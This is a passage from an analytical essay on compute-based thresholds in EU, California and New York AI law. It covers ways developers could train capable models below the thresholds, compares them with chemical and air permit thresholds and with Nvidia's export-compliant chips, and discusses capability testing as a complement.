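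A reasonable argument for leaving out the teacher's training is that one teacher can have several students, and counting all of its training toward each would exaggerate how much computing went into them. But a student may get much of its ability from the teacher. New York's legislature first tried to address this by covering any model distilled from a frontier model if the distilled model cost more than $5 million in computing (Hunton, *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*). The amended definition has no such clause.

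A company may also keep the teacher model internal. The EU's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used only for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. California's rules cover anyone who has trained a frontier model and require large developers to report on the risks of using one internally. An unreleased teacher is therefore easier to overlook in Europe than in California.

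Finally, the compute total is an estimate, and it can be much less accurate than an operator's measurement of the weight of an ammonia delivery. The Commission accepts any method that the provider honestly believes is accurate to within 30 percent. If a provider reports 9 × 10^24 FLOP, the true figure could be as low as 6.3 × 10^24 or as high as 1.17 × 10^25, which is above the threshold.

### Getting more from less training

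A developer can also make a model more capable without a matching increase in training compute. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) discusses four ways to do this and proposes a fix for each. The paper predates the California and New York laws, and its main American example is President Biden's 2023 executive order, which President Trump revoked in January 2025.

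Extensive fine-tuning can amount to a second round of general training, and the executive order did not make clear whether it counted toward the threshold. Pistillo and Villalobos proposed counting it only if it exceeded 15 percent of the original compute, which they estimated was about the smallest increase that produces a detectable general improvement. This would exempt the many people who make small adjustments to published models, but it would also create another cutoff. A developer could train a model with 9 × 10^25 operations, add 14 percent in fine-tuning, and still count as below the threshold despite using 1.03 × 10^26 in total. California and New York avoid this problem by counting all fine-tuning compute.

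They estimate that reusing an existing model, through distillation or related methods, may cut the compute needed by as much as a factor of ten. They suggest either covering every student model whose teacher model was above the threshold or lowering the threshold tenfold for models built this way. The Commission adopted neither option in its guidelines six months later.

The tenfold figure is weakly supported. Pistillo and Villalobos derive it partly from student models that are up to ten times smaller than their teacher models, but a smaller model does not necessarily take less compute to train. The Commission's guidelines list a model with 600 million parameters that took 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP to train and one with 3.8 billion that took 7.5 × 10^22. The smaller model took more because its developer trained it on about eleven times as much text. Pistillo and Villalobos acknowledge that the experiments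 behind their estimates were not designed to measure these savings in compute.

Developers can also enlarge a trained model by adding parameters and training it further. In the studies that Pistillo and Villalobos collected, this saved between 20 and 76 percent of the compute needed to train the larger model from scratch. The Commission requires providers to count the compute used to train any existing weights they build on, so they cannot leave out the first stage, but the rule does not adjust for the saving. Pistillo and Villalobos would lower the threshold for enlarged models to account for it.

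The remaining method moves computing from training to use. A model can produce many candidate answers and choose among them, or work on a problem for longer. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that, for many tasks, using 100 to 1,000 times as much computing per request can substitute for about a hundredfold increase in training compute. None of the three laws counts computing used this way.

One proposal is to convert the extra computing per request into an equivalent amount of training compute and add it to the total. This would be difficult to apply because the customer often decides how long a model works on a problem, and may do so months after training ends. Cost somewhat limits the use of extra computing per request in place of more training, since the developer pays for additional training once but somebody pays for the extra computing at every request. A person with one valuable or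 dangerous task might still pay for it.

Heim and Koessler are less worried about circumvention. They argue that, with a given design and training method, a developer who uses less compute generally gets a weaker model, and that better methods are ordinary technical progress. This holds for a developer choosing between two training runs in the same month. The argument is weaker for a threshold that stays fixed for years, because better methods have the same effect on safety whether they come from ordinary progress or from attempts to avoid the law.

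### Models near the cutoffs

The available counts do not show the leading developers stopping at the EU threshold of 10^25 FLOP. About 20 models had passed it by December 2024, according to Pistillo and Villalobos, while no known model had passed 10^26 FLOP. Bertuzzi reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (April 2026) that tens of models were likely to pass the EU threshold in the following months.

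Staying below a fixed compute threshold puts a leading developer at a competitive disadvantage. When Heim and Koessler wrote, the compute used for the largest models was growing about fourfold a year. After two years, a developer that stopped at the threshold while its rivals continued at that pace would be using a sixteenth as much compute as they were.

For a developer who only slightly exceeds the threshold, trimming is cheap. Pistillo and Villalobos use a scaling law in which a model's error changes with compute roughly as

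error ∝ compute^(−0.15)

Cutting a planned run from 1.2 × 10^25 to 10^25 FLOP would raise the error by less than 3 percent, compared with about 23 percent for a run cut from 4 × 10^25. So if developers avoid the threshold, they will most likely be companies a little behind the leaders, like the plants that would have been slightly over the air permit limit.

France and Germany pressed for a higher threshold to help local firms, according to *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025). This shows that the duties triggered by the threshold matter to some developers or their governments, but it does not show that any developer reduced a training run because of them.

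Developers also have ordinary reasons to train a model below the threshold, since smaller models are cheaper to run and need fewer chips. In July 2024 Meta released Llama 3.1, a family of models that included one with 70 billion parameters and one with 405 billion, both trained on about 15 trillion tokens. By the Commission's formula, training the first took 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP and the second 3.6 × 10^25. The smaller model is below the EU threshold, but Meta is unlikely to have been avoiding the law, because it released the larger one, which is well above the threshold, at the same time.

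DeepSeek, a Chinese company with limited access to the best chips, released its V3 model in December 2024. V3 uses 37 billion parameters for each token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which took about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. It performed about as well as leading models trained with much more compute. Skilled engineering and a shortage of chips are enough to explain the low figure, so DeepSeek need not have been trying to avoid European law.

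The California law gives large developers less reason to keep a single model below the compute threshold. It covers anyone who "has trained" a frontier model, so a company that has already crossed the threshold remains a frontier developer even if its next model stays below it. This resembles EPA's old "once in, always in" policy for air pollution. The developer would avoid the duties specific to the new model, such as a transparency report, but would still need a safety framework for the older one if its revenue was high enough. A company that has never crossed the threshold has more to gain from staying below it.

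Economists found bunching in air permits using data on tens of thousands of facilities. Far fewer AI models are near either compute threshold, and many developers do not publish their compute totals. The Commission's 30 percent margin of error could also hide a gap as narrow as the one above the 100-ton limit, which is about 24 percent. Even an accurate plot with a cluster at 9 × 10^24 would not show why the developers had stopped there.

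Planning records would be better evidence. The Commission expects providers to estimate their compute before a large run, document their assumptions and monitor the total during training. If a developer planned a run of 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP and cut it to 9 × 10^24 after legal advice, the change should appear in those records. The records would look different if the run had ended early because the model had stopped improving.

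### Chips designed to fit export limits

The chips used for training offer a much clearer case of designing to a limit. In October 2022 the US Commerce Department restricted exports to China of advanced AI chips that had both a processing score of at least 4,800 and the ability to exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. The processing score is a chip's speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation.

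Nvidia's A100, then a common chip for training AI, performs 312 trillion 16-bit operations a second, as Heim and Koessler note. Its score is therefore

312 × 16 = 4,992

The A100 also exchanges data at 600 gigabytes a second, so it met both tests. Within about a month, Nvidia was offering Chinese customers the A800, which had the same processing speed but exchanged data at only 400 gigabytes a second. Nvidia said openly that the chip stayed within the government's limit and that customers could not program it to exceed that limit. It later modified its next chip in a similar way to make the H800, and DeepSeek used 2,048 H800s to train V3.

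In October 2023, the Commerce Department dropped the data-exchange test, kept the processing score, and added a measure of processing power per unit of chip area, with lower score limits for denser chips. These changes stopped sales of the A800 and H800 to China without a license. Nvidia then designed the H20, which scored 2,368, just below one of the new limits, 2,400.

| Chip | Processing score | Data exchange, GB per second |
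|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 |
| H20 | 2,368 | 900 |

Nvidia made data exchange faster than on the original chip once regulators stopped limiting it. The H20 was slow for training, but its large, fast memory made it useful for running trained models. In April 2025 the government told Nvidia it would need a license to sell the H20 to China, and the company took a $4.5 billion charge. That summer the administration changed its policy and allowed sales.

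Nvidia's intent is unusually easy to establish because it published the specifications and said what the A800 was for. The chips also show how a company can pass a narrow test by removing one feature while keeping most of the capability. But Nvidia had much more reason to stay under the limit than most AI developers do. It needed a license to sell chips above the limit in a very large market, whereas a developer above the EU or California compute threshold can still release its model after some additional work.

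### How far the chemical comparison goes

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) draws on nuclear power, aviation and shipping, where regulators set limits on the estimated risk itself. This section's comparison with threshold quantities rests on the chemical record described earlier, not on that paper.

Compute thresholds create similar incentives. A developer that trains a model with 9.9 × 10^25 operations avoids all of California's duties for frontier models, provided it has not trained a larger one. It would gain nothing more under that law by stopping at 5 × 10^25. The legal scholar Sandra Wachter, quoted by Pistillo and Villalobos, argues that the EU threshold likewise encourages providers to get below the number without necessarily making their models less dangerous.

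Regulators also get less information about models below the threshold. California encourages but does not require frontier developers to report critical incidents involving their smaller models, much as EPA invites sites that leave RMP to say which safer technologies they adopted. A developer with no frontier model does not have to report. The California legislature acknowledged in SB 53 that models that are behind the frontier or come from smaller companies might pose catastrophic risks in the future and require another law.

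The physical part of the comparison is much weaker. In twenty years, a smaller stock of ammonia will still mean a smaller worst accident. Better training methods, by contrast, steadily raise what a developer can achieve with a fixed amount of compute. Suppose the compute needed for a given level of ability halves every year. After four years, a model trained with 9 × 10^24 FLOP would match one that had originally needed

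9 × 10^24 × 2^4 = 1.44 × 10^26 FLOP

The new model would be below the EU threshold, but the old one would have been above California's. An equivalent chemical rule would keep its threshold at 10,000 pounds while ammonia became twice as poisonous every year.

AI models also differ from chemicals in that they can be copied. Splitting a stock of ammonia does not increase the total, but a developer can run thousands of copies of a model from a single training run, and if it publishes the parameters, anyone with suitable hardware can make more. Training compute measures how much computation went into producing the model, not how widely the model is used. A popular model below the threshold could therefore expose more people to harm than a larger one that only a few researchers use.

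Heim and Koessler recognize that some models trained with little compute could pose significant risks, and they look partly to other kinds of regulation to address them. A model built for one dangerous scientific task might be an example. Lowering the general threshold from 10^26 to 5 × 10^25 would do little to catch it. The closest chemical parallel may be substances missing from the lists, such as the ammonium nitrate at West, because the rules don't cover them in any amount.

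AI regulators have one practical advantage over EPA, which is that they have far fewer organizations to watch. Pistillo and Villalobos counted fewer than 40 organizations with models above 10^24 FLOP at the end of 2024. The number has probably grown a lot since then, but a regulator could still contact every developer within a factor of ten of the EU threshold. EPA could not do the same for every warehouse and farm supplier that keeps slightly less than a threshold quantity.

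### Moving the threshold and testing capabilities

Supporters of compute thresholds can answthat none of this rules out using them as a first filter. Heim and Koessler propose that passing the threshold should lead to notification and testing, and that the test results should decide which precautions the developer must take. Koessler and colleagues likewise want companies to rely mainly on capability thresholds, which are defined by what a model can do.

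Using a compute threshold as a filter to trigger tests is a good answer to the complaint that compute measures danger poorly. A harmless model above the threshold goes through some unnecessary tests, and its developer can then show that it needs no further precautions. The answer is weaker for dangerous models below the threshold, because the filter does not trigger tests for them.

The EU can regulate models built just under its compute threshold in two ways. The Commission can designate a model as having systemic risk whatever its training compute, on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel. The law also covers any model whose capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models, and training compute above 10^25 FLOP only creates a presumption that a model has reached that level. The Commission expects the level to rise as the leading models improve.

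Until the Commission adopts other measures, only the compute tests trigger a notification, so in practice the provider of a capable model below 10^25 FLOP has no numerical threshold that requires it to notify the Commission. The general duty clauses for chemicals have a similar weakness, since they depend on an agency finding the site. As of October 2026, the Commission had not requested technical standards for general-purpose models, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025). The Commission relies on a code of practice instead.

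The Commission can also change the threshold without a new act of the European Parliament. A review was among its priorities for 2026, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026), but Bertuzzi reported in April that it had not committed to a change. California's Department of Technology must recommend any updates to the definitions every year, starting by January 1, 2027, but only the legislature can adopt them. New York's new AI office must include any recommended changes to the law in its annual reports from 2028.

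It is unclear whether regulators should lower or raise the compute threshold as training methods improve. Smaller runs produce more capable models, which is a reason to lower it. But a fixed threshold also covers more and more developers, including some with little money and models far behind the leaders, so there is a case for raising it. Heim and Koessler add other possible reasons to raise it. Regulators may learn that models above the threshold pose little danger, or that society has become better at withstanding attacks.

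Raising the compute threshold to keep up with the leading models makes sense if the danger comes mainly from a model being the most capable in the world. If the danger comes from a fixed ability, such as giving expert help with a biological weapon, the threshold should fall as developers need less compute to produce that ability. A single threshold cannot both rise and fall, which is a strong reason to combine it with capability tests.

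Those tests are easier to apply below the threshold than chemical inspections are. Outside researchers can test a publicly available model without knowing how much compute went into it, and the Commission's scientific panel can use their results when deciding whether to issue an alert. Models that a company uses only internally are harder to check, because outsiders may not know they exist.
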